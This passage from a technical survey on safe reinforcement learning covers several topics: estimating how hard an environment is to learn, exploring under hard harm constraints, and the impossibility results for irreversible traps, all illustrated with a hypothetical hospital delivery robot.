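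This proof doesn't match the paper's set-up, which assumes that the learner knows the mean rewards but not the transition probabilities. In the proof, the unknown is a mean reward. Each step in the laboratory gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random, and p is the same in both environments. This looks easy to fix by replacing the random reward with a random move to one of two states with known rewards, although the example would then need more than three states. Zurek and Chen also proved in their 2024 paper that the span cannot be estimated in general, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this example.

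### The diameter

The diameter ignores rewards, so it cannot jump when the best policy changes. It depends only on travel times between states, and these change by only a small fraction if the error in the transition probabilities is well below 1/D, where D is the diameter. The number of samples needed for that precision grows as D².

Tuynman and colleagues adapt an earlier procedure that uses this. It starts with a low guess for the diameter and samples every action in every state often enough to estimate travel times reliably if the guess is right. It then calculates the travel time between the two places hardest to connect, using the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. If this time exceeds the guess, the procedure doubles the guess and collects more data. Otherwise it stops and reports a somewhat inflated figure, which lies between D and 4D with high probability.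 If the building contained a place from which the robot could never return, the procedure would keep doubling its guess forever.

The reported figure is also an upper bound on the bias span, which never exceeds the diameter. Tuynman and colleagues therefore feed it into Zurek and Chen's 2023 method, and the combination needs no prior knowledge of the environment. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with S states and A actions, the two stages take about

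D²S²A samples to bound the diameter, and SAD/ε² samples to learn.

The first cost is D·S·ε² times the second. Estimation is therefore cheaper than learning only if ε is below 1/√(DS). The following figures are for environments with four actions:

| States | Diameter | Permitted error ε | Samples to bound the diameter | Samples to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.01 | 160,000 | 8 million |
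| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 40 billion | 40 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 40 billion | 400 billion |

In the large environment, bounding the diameter takes a tenth as much data as learning a policy within 0.001 of the best, but a thousand times as much as learning one within 0.1. The estimator needs more data in the second case because it has to check all the travel times, most of which a learner can ignore if it only has to be roughly right. Tuynman and colleagues' claim that the combined method is near-optimal applies to small values of ε. The D²S²A figure is the amount of data one procedure needs, and a better procedure might need less.

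For a robot that has to travel to each state instead of sampling it at will, both terms grow by a further factor of about D. The bias span is a worse guide in that setting, because even its true value doesn't show how long learning will take. Tuynman and colleagues describe an environment where the robot earns a reward of 1 per step in its home state but very occasionally slips into a maze, from which only one exact sequence of actions leads back. With ten states and four actions, there are 4⁹, or about 262,000, possible sequences. The span is at most ten, but the number of steps needed to learn a good policy is at least proportional to 262,000/ε.

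The diameter does reflect the maze, but it can instead overstate the difficulty, as it did for the door that led only to a cupboard. Even a bound within a factor of four of the diameter may therefore greatly overstate the difficulty.

### How good a predictor could become

For a simpler question about prediction, estimating difficulty takes a much smaller fraction of the data that learning needs. Suppose the hospital wants to predict how long a trip will take from 10,000 features, such as the hour, the staffing of each ward and the state of each door. A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Finding the best weights takes about d examples, where d is the number of features. Kong and Valiant (2019), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, showed that about √d examples are enough to estimate how well the best linear predictor would do.

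In the simplest case, the features are uncorrelated and everything has mean zero and variance one. If x is the list of features, y the outcome and β the list of best weights, the share of the variation in y that a linear predictor can explain is β·β, the sum of the squared weights. The estimate of it from n examples is

2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

The average value of y times x is β, so the dot product of these vectors from two independent examples is β·β on average. A single pair gives an estimate with a variance of about d, but n examples make about n²/2 pairs, so the noise starts to average out once n is around √d. The method can work with this few examples because it estimates only one number, whereas a learner has to estimate all d weights.

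For 10,000 features, √d is 100, but 100 examples are not enough in practice. If the outcomes are pure noise, the standard error of the estimate is about √(2d)/n. That is 1.4 for 100 examples, which is useless for a share between 0 and 1. It falls to 0.14 for 1,000 examples and 0.05 for 3,000. *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (Kong, Valiant and Brunskill, 2019) gives a more cautious guarantee for normally distributed features. The mean squared error is at most (9d + 3n)/n², which corresponds to a typical error of at most about 0.30 for 1,000 examples and 0.10 for 3,000. So the hospital would need between 1,000 and 3,000 examples to get a useful answer. A predictor fitted to 1,000 examples would explain only about a tenth of the variation, even if a perfect linear predictor existed. The advantage of estimating over learning grows with the number of features,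 since a hundred times as many features require only ten times as many examples for the same error.

The outcome can depend on the features in any way. If the relationship isn't linear, the estimate describes the best linear approximation to it. But the method assumes that extreme values are not too common and, most importantly, that the analyst knows how the features vary together. Without that knowledge, the method could miss a strong signal in a combination of features that barely varies. Kong and Valiant prove that without any such assumptions, no method can even distinguish perfectly predictable outcomes from pure noise unless the number of examples is proportional to d. If the analyst doesn't know how the features vary together but can assume limits on the variation and the weights, large problems still need fewer than d examples, though the number gets closer to d as the permitted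 error shrinks.

Examples without outcomes can supply the missing knowledge. Kong and Valiant put the number needed at around d/ε² for d features and an error of ε, or on the order of a million for 10,000 features and an error of 0.1. That is a lot, but a hospital could collect these examples from door sensors and staffing records without putting a robot in the corridor, so harmless observation can replace some of the risky observation in this case.

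### The value of the best policy

Kong and colleagues extended the idea from prediction to choosing actions. They study contextual bandits, where the learner sees a list of features, picks one of K actions and receives a reward. Its choice does not affect what it sees next. They assume that each action's expected reward is a linear function of the features. To estimate how much the best policy would earn, they first estimate the average reward of each action and, by the pairs method, how the rewards of different actions vary together. They then simulate many situations from these estimates and average the highest reward in each. This method takes about √d/ε² samples per action, ignoring logarithmic factors, and does not identify the best policy.

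One test of the method used joke ratings. The task was to choose one of ten jokes for each user, based on 2,000 features derived from the user's ratings of 90 other jokes. The best linear policy would have earned an average rating of 2.98 out of 5, and the method estimated this value to within about 0.1 using data from 500 users. With only 100 features, the best policy would have earned 2.81. An error of 0.1 is large compared with the difference of 0.17, so the estimates may not show a designer whether the extra features are worth having. The estimates improved with 1,000 users or more.

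In a second test, the task was to choose one of five concentrations for each of 26,555 chemicals to inhibit the growth of lung cancer cells. About 500 samples per concentration gave an accurate estimate, while a standard learning algorithm had not found a good policy after 20,000 rounds. This comparison somewhat overstates the estimator's advantage, because always choosing the highest concentration was nearly optimal, and a learner that ignored the features would probably have found that policy quickly.

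Fewer samples do not necessarily mean less harm. The estimator tries every action equally often, so if one of five manoeuvres is dangerous, it makes up a fifth of the samples. A learner, by contrast, can drop a bad action as soon as the evidence is clear. Kong and colleagues prove that choosing actions adaptively can hardly reduce the number of samples the estimate needs, but they do not account for the harm done in collecting them.

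The saving in data also disappears when the actions share no features. Lee, Kong and colleagues (2023) show in *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* that with K unrelated actions, estimating the best average reward to within ε takes on the order of K/ε² samples, as does finding a nearly best action. This applies to the robot with two routes to the laboratory, which can't find out that 90 percent punctuality is achievable without more or less finding the route that achieves it.

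The value of the best policy describes what the robot could eventually achieve but not how long that would take, so it does not measure difficulty in the sense that the diameter does. An operator deciding whether to deploy needs to know both the achievable performance and the time it would take to reach it.

### Learning without an estimate

A learner that adjusts to its environment as it goes may not need an estimate of difficulty at all. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, present an algorithm that works as follows:

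1. Sample every action in every state a few times, and double the number of samples in each later round.
2. Plan with several different horizons. For each, calculate a floor for the average reward of the policy found and a ceiling for the average reward of any policy.
3. Stop when the floor and ceiling for one of the horizons are within ε of each other.

Apart from logarithmic factors, this takes no more samples than the best method that is given the bias span in advance. This is consistent with the result of Tuynman and colleagues, because the algorithm never determines the span. In the three-state example, a robot that works in the pharmacy is within 0.001 of the best possible reward whether R is 0.499 or 0.501. A learner with an ε of 0.1 can therefore stop without determining which policy is best. Zurek and Chen found the same of the environments in their own impossibility proof, which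 are among the hardest for estimating the span but not for learning. They suggest that, conversely, it may be possible to estimate the span in environments that are hard to learn.

This weakens the case for measuring the span in advance, at least for learners in a simulator. The theory offers much less for a robot that has to walk from state to state. Zurek and Chen discuss an algorithm by Boone and Zhang that also achieves the best regret without knowing the span, but its guarantee appears to take effect only after a number of steps on the order of S⁴⁰A²⁰ times the tenth power of the span. Even with three states, two actions and a span of 1/2, that is about 10²² steps.

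A hospital using an adaptive learner also finds out how hard the environment was only when the learner finishes. At the earlier rate of one contact per 100 trips, the robot will have touched people ten times if it finishes after 1,000 trips and a thousand times if it finishes after 100,000. A hospital that would accept ten contacts but not a thousand has to decide whether to let the robot start before it knows which to expect.

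The hospital could set a limit of 1,000 trips and withdraw the robot if it hasn't finished by then. That may be good enough for many deployments, but in a hard building the hospital will have accepted ten contacts for a robot it cannot use. A manufacturer that repeats this in 50 hard buildings causes 500 contacts. If a test of 100 trips could tell the two kinds of building apart, it would cause about 50 contacts in the same buildings. The two kinds of building differ by a factor of 100, so an estimate within a factor of four would be plenty.

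An early estimate can also change what the operator deploys. Lee and colleagues mention educational software that learned which activities to give students, even though some of the activities contributed little. If the designers had known early that even the best policy would perform poorly, they could have stopped and added better activities. An upper bound on the best achievable reward can be enough for such decisions, and Lee and colleagues give a practical method for estimating one from about √d/ε² samples. If the bound is below what the operator needs, the operator can stop. The upper bound in Zurek and Chen's algorithm can serve the same purpose during learning, since it is valid in every round with high probability. However, the best policy may still be poor when the upper bound is high, so a high bound is not a reason to go ahead.

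## Safety margins and the cost of exploring without breaking a limit

A difficulty measure that accounts for harm has to reflect how much room a learner has for mistakes. For a robot that must satisfy a hard constraint from its first shift, that room is the difference between the harm it is already known to cause and the most harm the constraint allows.

Suppose a shift has a cost of 1 if the robot delays a stretcher at least once and 0 otherwise, and the hospital limits the expected cost to 0.5. This limit is far too lax for a real hospital, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The baseline policy is to move slowly along the service corridors, and the operators know that it delays a stretcher in at most 40 percent of shifts. The initial margin, d, is the limit minus this known bound, or 0.1. The largest margin, ρ, is the limit minus the expected cost of the safest policy possible in the building.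 If that policy would delay a stretcher in 20 percent of shifts, ρ is 0.3, even if nobody has found it yet.

A hospital may also set several limits at once, such as one for stretchers and one for contacts with people. If αᵢ is limit i, βᵢ is the known bound on the baseline's cost and Cᵢ(π) is the expected cost of policy π, then

d = min over i of (αᵢ − βᵢ), and ρ = max over π of min over i of (αᵢ − Cᵢ(π)).

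Researchers call ρ the Slater margin. It is at least d, because the baseline is one of the policies it covers. The operators know d from the start, but ρ depends on corridors and people the robot has not yet encountered.

### Mixing an untested policy with the baseline

The robot has to run a new policy to learn about it, but for all anyone knows, the new policy will hold up a stretcher in every shift. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, deal with this by drawing lots. At the start of each episode, their algorithm S-OPS chooses at random between the baseline and the new policy, and follows its choice to the end. Let α be the limit, β the known bound on the baseline's cost, and w the highest cost of the new policy that is consistent with the data. If w is above α, the algorithm picks the baseline with probability

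λ = (w − α)/(w − β).

The expected cost of the draw is then at most λβ + (1 − λ)w, which equals α, so the limit holds even if the new policy is as bad as possible.

With a limit of 0.5, a worst-case cost of 1 and a baseline cost of 0.4, the baseline's share of shifts, λ, is 0.5/0.6, or about 83 percent, and the new policy runs in one shift out of six. If the baseline's cost is 0.49, λ rises to 0.5/0.51, or about 98 percent, and the new policy runs in one shift out of 51. If the baseline's cost equals the limit, the initial margin is zero and the new policy never runs, so the baseline has to stay strictly under the limit.

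The delay is worst at the start. Once the data show that the new policy's cost is at most 0.6, a robot with the 0.49 baseline can run the policy in one shift out of 11. Once they show that the cost is at most 0.5, the robot can run it in every shift.

### How much data a strict limit requires

Constraints add little to the sample complexity if small violations are acceptable. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, found that the number of samples needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. But their final policy could exceed each limit slightly, and their learner could break the limits during training.

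Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much more data a learner needs if its final policy may not exceed the limit at all. Their learner has a simulator. Later rewards and costs count for less, by a discount factor γ per step, so that only about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. With S states, A actions and a permitted loss of reward ε, the learner needs about

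SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples if the policy may exceed the limit by ε, and
SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²) samples if it may not.

The first number is the same as for an MDP without constraints. The second is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ρ)², where (1 − γ)ρ is the largest margin as a fraction of the highest possible total cost. A strict limit therefore takes about 100 times as much data if that fraction is a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it is a hundredth. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

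They explain the factor with a choice between two actions, adapted here to the robot's routes. Suppose the fast route earns one point per trip but exceeds the limit on harm by 0.1, while the slow route earns nothing but stays 0.1 under it. The best safe policy uses each route for half the trips and earns 0.5 points per trip. If the robot overestimates the harm from the slow route by 0.002, it has to use that route for 50.5 percent of trips to be sure of staying within the limit, and it loses 0.005 points per trip. Now suppose the routes are only 0.01 above and below the limit. The same error forces the robot onto the slow route for 55.6 percent of trips, and it loses 0.056 points per trip, about eleven times as much. When the margin is ten times thinner, keeping the loss the same requires estimates of harm that are about ten times as precise, which takes about 100 times as many samples.

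Estimating the largest margin, ρ, takes fairly few samples in a simulator. Vaswani and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a high guess for ρ and keeps halving the guess, taking about four times as many samples each time, until the estimated margin is much larger than its error. This gives ρ to within 20 percent from about SA/((1 − γ)³ρ²) samples. If the final policy's reward must be within a tenth of the highest possible total, estimating ρ takes about a hundredth as much data as learning under the strict limit. Unlike the bias span, the largest margin can't jump when the environment changes slightly, because each policy's margin changes only slightly.

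However, the procedure samples every action in every state, whatever harm it does. In a real hospital, this would include driving at stretchers.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, present a method that uses no simulator and requires that every policy tried during learning satisfy the constraints. It adds the logarithm of the current margin, multiplied by a small weight, to the reward. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the learner back from the boundary. The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a similar method that satisfies the constraints only on average over the whole run. For an ε of 0.1, that is a hundred times as many. The method that uses averages can offset early violations with later caution, but Stradi and colleagues point out that avoiding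 one collision does not repair the damage from an earlier crash.

### Finding a safer baseline

If the initial margin is thin, a robot that keeps mixing new policies with its original baseline may learn slowly for a long time. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, present an algorithm that first looks for a safer baseline and only then learns to do the job well. They call it MA-OPS, for Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search. The search works as follows:

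1. Use the data so far to determine which costs and transition probabilities are still plausible.
2. Find the policy with the largest margin under the most favourable plausible values. This margin is the optimistic estimate of ρ, and with high probability it is at least as large as ρ.
3. Calculate the margin of the same policy under the least favourable plausible values. This is the pessimistic estimate, and with high probability it is no larger than the policy's true margin.
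4. If d is at least half the optimistic estimate, stop and keep the original baseline. If the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, stop and make the new policy the baseline.
5. Otherwise, mix the new policy with the original baseline by the rule above. Once the new policy has run for one episode, add the data from that episode and return to step 1.

Suppose d is 0.01, the optimistic estimate is 0.16 and the pessimistic estimate is 0.05. The search continues, because 0.05 is less than half of 0.16. Some shifts later the estimates are 0.12 and 0.07, and the search stops. The robot now has a baseline with a known margin of 0.07, so it can run an untested policy in one shift out of eight instead of one out of 51.

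The operators have also learned that ρ is between 0.07 and 0.12. Because of the stopping rule, the search always ends with ρ known to within a factor of two. Operators can therefore use MA-OPS to measure the largest margin in the real environment, and with high probability every episode of the measurement satisfies the constraints.

### How long the search takes

The search continues only while the two estimates differ by more than ρ/2, so the differences over n exploration episodes (those that run a new policy) sum to more than nρ/2. As data accumulate, this sum grows no faster than c√n, where c depends on the size of the environment. So nρ/2 is less than c√n, which means that n is less than 4c²/ρ². The number of exploration episodes is therefore at most on the order of 1/ρ², and the sum of the differences is at most on the order of 1/ρ.

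With a single limit, the baseline runs an average of (w − α)/d times before each exploration episode. The excess w − α never exceeds the difference between the two estimates, so the baseline episodes total about 1/(dρ). Since d is no larger than ρ, the whole search also takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes.

If ρ is 0.1 and we ignore constants, the search takes about 100 shifts when d is 0.1 and 1,000 when d is 0.01. At three shifts a day, that is about one month compared with eleven months. Both searches use on the order of 100 exploration shifts, and the additional 900 shifts all run the baseline.

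The full bound also includes a factor of L²X²A, where L is the number of steps in an episode, X the number of states and A the number of actions. For ten steps, 50 states and four actions, this factor is one million, which is too large to ignore in a forecast. The formula is therefore useful for comparing two starting points, but not for estimating how many months a hospital should set aside.

The thinner margin makes the search longer, but it need not cause more harm. If the baseline's true cost equals its known bound, each shift of the search has an expected cost at most d higher than a shift with the baseline alone. Over 1/(dρ) shifts, this adds up to at most 1/ρ, regardless of d. In the example, 100 shifts at up to 0.1 extra and 1,000 shifts at up to 0.01 extra both come to at most ten additional shifts with a delayed stretcher, leaving out the large constants that multiply both totals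 equally.

### The lower bound

Zuo and Stradi also proved that no other safe algorithm can avoid this dependence on d and ρ. Their proof centers on an example with three actions, which can again be read as routes. The baseline route earns nothing and has a cost of 0.5 − d. Two new routes each earn one point. One has a cost of 0.5 − ρ and the other 0.5 + 2ρ, but the robot doesn't know which is which.

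With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the new routes cost 0.4 and 0.7. If the robot uses them equally often, their average cost is 0.55, which is 0.05 over the limit. The baseline is only 0.01 under the limit, so the robot needs five baseline shifts to offset each shift on a new route. This equal split lets the robot use the new routes as often as possible while staying safe in both cases. In general, the two routes can take up at most 2d/(ρ + 2d) of the shifts. The robot needs on the order of 1/ρ² trials to find out which new route is safe. Only a share of about d/ρ of its shifts can be trials, so this takes about 1/(dρ) shifts, and the robot earns nothing in most of them.

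The full theorem applies to any algorithm that, with high probability, satisfies the constraint in every episode in all environments with margins d and ρ. In at least one of those environments, with constant probability, its regret over T episodes is at least on the order of

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

The first term comes from a similar example, in which the cost of the action with the highest reward is either exactly at the limit or very slightly above it. MA-OPS matches both terms, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the environment. Stradi and colleagues first proved a bound of √T/d² for S-OPS, which Zuo and Stradi improved to √T/d. For a million episodes with d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the improved bound for S-OPS is 100,000 and the bound for MA-OPS is 11,000, ignoring constants.

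The constants in the lower bound are small, so the proof guarantees a loss from the search of at least 1/(1,152dρ), which is less than one point for these margins. The bound shows that a thinner initial margin proportionally increases the worst-case loss from learning safely, but it doesn't show that any particular hospital will lose much.

### Estimating and lowering the price in advance

The operators know d before the robot explores, and they know that ρ is at least d. The search therefore takes at most on the order of 1/d² episodes, which is 100 for a d of 0.1 and 10,000 for a d of 0.01. They can use this bound to roughly rank buildings for the same robot in advance. ρ is only part of the difficulty, since a building with a large margin may still have many routes that are hard to tell apart.

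The operators can also increase d. Zuo and Stradi note that a small d may only reflect a cautious estimate of the baseline's cost. Suppose the baseline holds up a stretcher in 40 percent of shifts, but the operators have only established that the figure is below 49 percent. If they run the baseline alone for 400 shifts and observe a rate of 40 percent, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 45 percent. This raises d from 0.01 to 0.05 and shortens the search to about a fifth of its length, without the robot trying anything new.

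A low limit leaves much less room to explore, because costs can't be negative and so neither margin can be larger than the limit. If the hospital allows a collision in at most one shift in 1,000, then d and ρ are both at most 0.001, even if the baseline policy leaves the robot in its cupboard. The formula 1/(dρ) then gives at least a million shifts. Fewer exploration shifts may be enough, because averages are less noisy when events are rare. But the mixing rule still allows a completely untested policy in at most one shift in 1,000, which is about one shift a year.

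The robot can run the new policy more often if evidence from another source shows that the policy is not as bad as it could be. For example, if tests in a simulator with a known error show that it causes a collision in at most one shift in 100, w falls from 1 to 0.01, and the robot can run the policy in one shift out of ten.

### What can be reached when harm varies smoothly

The mixing rule treats a new policy as potentially disastrous until there is evidence about it. If similar settings cause similar harm, the robot can learn something about a setting before trying it. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) presented in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, relies on this. It starts with at least one setting that is known to be safe and assumes that harm changes by at most K per unit of distance between settings. A new setting x counts as safe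 if some setting x′ that is already known to be safe satisfies

harm(x′) + ε + K × distance(x, x′) ≤ limit,

where ε is the error in the measured harm. (Sui and colleagues write this as a performance score that must stay above a threshold, which is equivalent.) The algorithm can then test x and use the result to certify further settings. The settings it can certify by repeating this step form the reachable safe set.

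Suppose the setting is the robot's speed. At 0.5 metres per second, the measured harm is 0.30, with an error of at most 0.02, and the limit is 0.5. This leaves a margin of 0.18. If harm rises by at most 0.5 for each additional metre per second, the robot can safely test speeds up to 0.86 metres per second. If harm could rise by as much as 2, it can only test up to 0.59 metres per second. The steps get shorter as the measured harm approaches the limit. Doctors who raise the dose of a new drug in small steps make a similar assumption about how fast harm can rise.

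At each step, SafeOpt looks at the certified settings that might be the best or might help certify new ones, and tests the one whose value is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, it tests only safe settings and finds one within ε of the best in the reachable set. The number of tests this guarantee requires grows with the size of the reachable set and with 1/ε². They evaluated the algorithm on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where it has to avoid painful settings.

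SafeOpt may be unable to reach the best setting, even when that setting is safe. Suppose that between 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second, people misjudge whether they can step in front of the robot, and harm exceeds the limit. At 1.4 they let it pass, and harm is low again. SafeOpt can't test 1.4 unless K is small enough to certify it as safe from a slower speed. Sui and colleagues note that no algorithm that learns harm only to within ε could establish that a setting outside the reachable set is safe. MA-OPS could test 1.4 directly, by running it rarely enough for the baseline to offset the possible harm, because its limit applies to the average over the random draw. SafeOpt requires each setting it tests to satisfy the limit.

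SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the value of K, which tests in the safe range can't establish. These tests can show that harm changes with speed by at least a certain rate, but the steepest change may be at an untested speed. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tunes the controllers of small drones without specifying K. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at each untested setting and gives an error band. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also uses the statistical model to determine which untested settings are safe.

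The error band also depends on an assumption, a bound on how irregular the true function can be. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) consider this bound very difficult to derive from practical knowledge. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proper error band with a rule of thumb, and so lost the theoretical guarantee of safety. Their alternative, LoSBO, can stay safe without the bound but requires K. An engineer can at least argue about how much more harm a robot might do at a slightly higher speed, though the answer is still an assumption about speeds the robot has not tried.

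### Premises that may fail in a real deployment

The mixing rule needs a baseline that is actually safe. Stradi and colleagues think one is usually available in practice, because a system can often do nothing. But stopping can be unsafe, as in the narrow corridor with the stretchers. If the operators believe the baseline's cost is at most 0.49 but it is actually 0.55, the robot exceeds the limit even in shifts when it tries nothing new.

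Stradi and colleagues also present an algorithm for learners that start without a known safe policy. It breaks the constraints while searching for one, and the total violation stays below a bound that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. But this bound is on the order of 1/ρ⁴, which is 10,000 when ρ is 0.1, ignoring constant factors. A known safe baseline can therefore prevent a great deal of harm, and certifying one may be worth considerable effort.

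The learner also has to observe the harm. If the staff report only half of the shifts in which the robot holds up a stretcher, a policy with a true cost of 0.8 appears to cost 0.4. The robot may then adopt it as a baseline with a margin of 0.1, although it is 0.3 over the limit. More data make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error. Searching for the largest margin can make the problem worse, because it favours policies whose harm goes unrecorded. For example, a robot that holds up stretchers only where nobody files reports would seem very safe.

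MA-OPS also assumes that every episode starts afresh and that costs and transition probabilities stay the same, though rewards may change between episodes. A trap would break the first assumption, because the next shift could not start afresh. The second would fail if nurses gradually stopped making way for the robot. This is a bigger problem for thin margins, because an eleven-month search gives people more time to change their behaviour than a one-month search.

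Finally, these guarantees limit expected harm. In the first example, the new policy runs in one shift out of six and may hold up a stretcher every time. The five quieter shifts bring the average down to the limit, but they don't help the patients on the sixth. A hospital that finds this unacceptable can require each policy to satisfy the limit on its own, as SafeOpt does, and give up the policies it can't certify from their neighbours. Even then, if the limit is one collision in 1,000 shifts and the robot is exactly at the limit in every shift, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 shifts is about 63 percent.

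## Harm that cannot be undone

When a limit applies to average harm, quiet shifts can offset a bad one, but they cannot make up for a trap, because no later action can undo its harm. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap mathematically as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. For example, a robot that enters a trap and loses one delivery in every later shift will have lost 1,000 deliveries after 1,000 shifts, however well it behaves. Rare but repeatable harm is a different problem, since an operator can in principle learn its rate by counting.

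Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps, often by assuming ergodicity, which means that a learner can eventually get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Under a condition of this kind, *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that a single learning policy can eventually do as well as the best policy in every such environment. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. Other theory assumes that the learner returns to its starting point after every episode, but a hospital that resets its robot overnight cannot undo a patient's broken hip.

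### Two hospitals that produce the same data

Suppose two hospitals are identical except for the scanner in one room. The room has a door on the robot's usual route and a second exit near the laboratory, but the robot has never used the door. In one hospital, the room holds a CT scanner, which uses X-rays, and the shortcut saves enough time for one more delivery per shift. In the other, it holds an MRI scanner, whose magnet could pull a steel robot into the machine and kill the patient inside.

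Any record of trips by other routes is equally likely in both hospitals. By Bayes' rule,

odds of MRI after the trips = odds before × P(data | MRI) / P(data | CT),

and the fraction is exactly 1. Operators who gave the MRI scanner a 10 percent chance at the start should still give it 10 percent after 10,000 trips. The robot has the same problem, because it chooses its actions from the same data. If it has a 99 percent chance of never trying the door in the MRI hospital, it also has a 99 percent chance of never trying it in the CT hospital, where it then gives up 1,000 deliveries over 1,000 shifts. A pilot that leaves out the door produces the same results in both buildings, and a pilot that includes it may kill somebody.

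The argument has five premises, and each way around it rejects one of them:

1. Some action may lead into a trap. Researchers reject this when they assume ergodicity or a reset after every episode.
2. Nobody knows in advance which action it is. Operators with enough prior knowledge can reject this.
3. Experience elsewhere has no bearing on the untried action. This fails if similar situations have similar consequences.
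4. The robot can find out what the action does only by taking it. This fails if the robot can ask someone.
5. The robot has to do nearly as well as the best policy in either hospital. An operator who is willing to forgo the shortcut forever can drop this requirement.

If the first four premises hold, data collected without using the door cannot show whether it leads to a trap. If the fifth holds too, no learning method can succeed in both hospitals. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* gives the general result that when a single bad action can trap a learner for good, no method can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time.

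A safe fallback does not solve the problem by itself. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can either follow its existing policy or do nothing, which always earns zero. They compare a world where the policy earns one point per round with one where using it even once loses about as many points as the learner could ever earn. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that never uses the policy forgoes 1,000 points in the first world, and a learner that uses it once loses 999 in the second. If the two worlds are equally likely, every method therefore loses at least 499.5 points on average.

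### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show what happens to a learner that insists on the fifth premise. They consider agents that eventually become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. In symbols,

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1, in every computable environment,

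where V^π(hₜ) is the future reward the agent can expect from its policy π after the history hₜ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V*(hₜ) is the most that any policy could expect from there. This is a lenient standard. An agent in a trap counts as optimal if no other action would improve its position.

The theorem also needs the "No Heaven" assumption that, in the agent's actual environment, no course of action leads to nearly the maximum reward forever. Any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability within a fixed number of steps. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for being unable to destroy itself.

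The proof uses the two-hospital argument in reverse. Suppose the agent has gone through the door five times and will never do so again. Some computable environment has looked the same so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after the sixth attempt. The agent has to become optimal there too, so it can't stop at five attempts or at any other number. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000. Agents that become optimal only on average over time do little better, because for them every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

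A hospital need not treat the theorem as a forecast, since it gives no timescale and concerns agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, including one where the sixth attempt leads to paradise. A delivery robot doesn't need to consider so many possibilities. Inaccessibility can also be harmless. If the hospital permanently locks the scanning room, the robot loses only a shortcut, and Cohen and colleagues would not call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. The theorem does rule out a learner that is both safe and certain to become optimal in whatever environment it is placed. An ideal Bayesian agent may at some point judge that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

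### Prior knowledge and similarity

The simplest precaution is for the hospital to tell the operators where its MRI scanner is so that they can mark the room as forbidden, but this only covers traps that somebody has thought of. Moldovan and Abbeel propose the more general rule of exploring only in ways that preserve a route back. The operators then do not have to list the traps, but they still need a model of which moves are reversible. That model has to include the patients, because a robot that runs someone over can usually drive back to where it was, while the injury may be permanent. Finding the best policy under the rule is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel's efficient algorithm may explore less than it safely could.

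The initial margin that safe learners rely on is prior knowledge too. Liaw and Plaut point out that these methods also assume a ceiling on the harm in any one step. The mixing rule allowed an untested policy in one shift out of six when that ceiling was 1. It would allow it in about one shift out of 10,000 if the ceiling were 1,000, and never if there were no ceiling.

Liaw and Plaut replace the ceiling with an assumption like SafeOpt's, that the reward from acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations and that the robot's existing policy does well in familiar ones. A single attempt close to a familiar situation can therefore lose only a little on average. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situations and stops acting in any part of it where the evidence shows harm. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, the average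 loss per round tends to zero, but the bound on the loss grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation. In their pair of worlds, every situation is far from the familiar ones, so the learner has no safe place to start.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines similarity with the rule of keeping a route back. In a simulation of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, a rover entered only places it predicted were safe and had a safe way out. It explored over 80 percent of the ground it could safely reach. A version that didn't require a way out soon had no safe path to its next target, and one that moved at random eventually attempted something unsafe.

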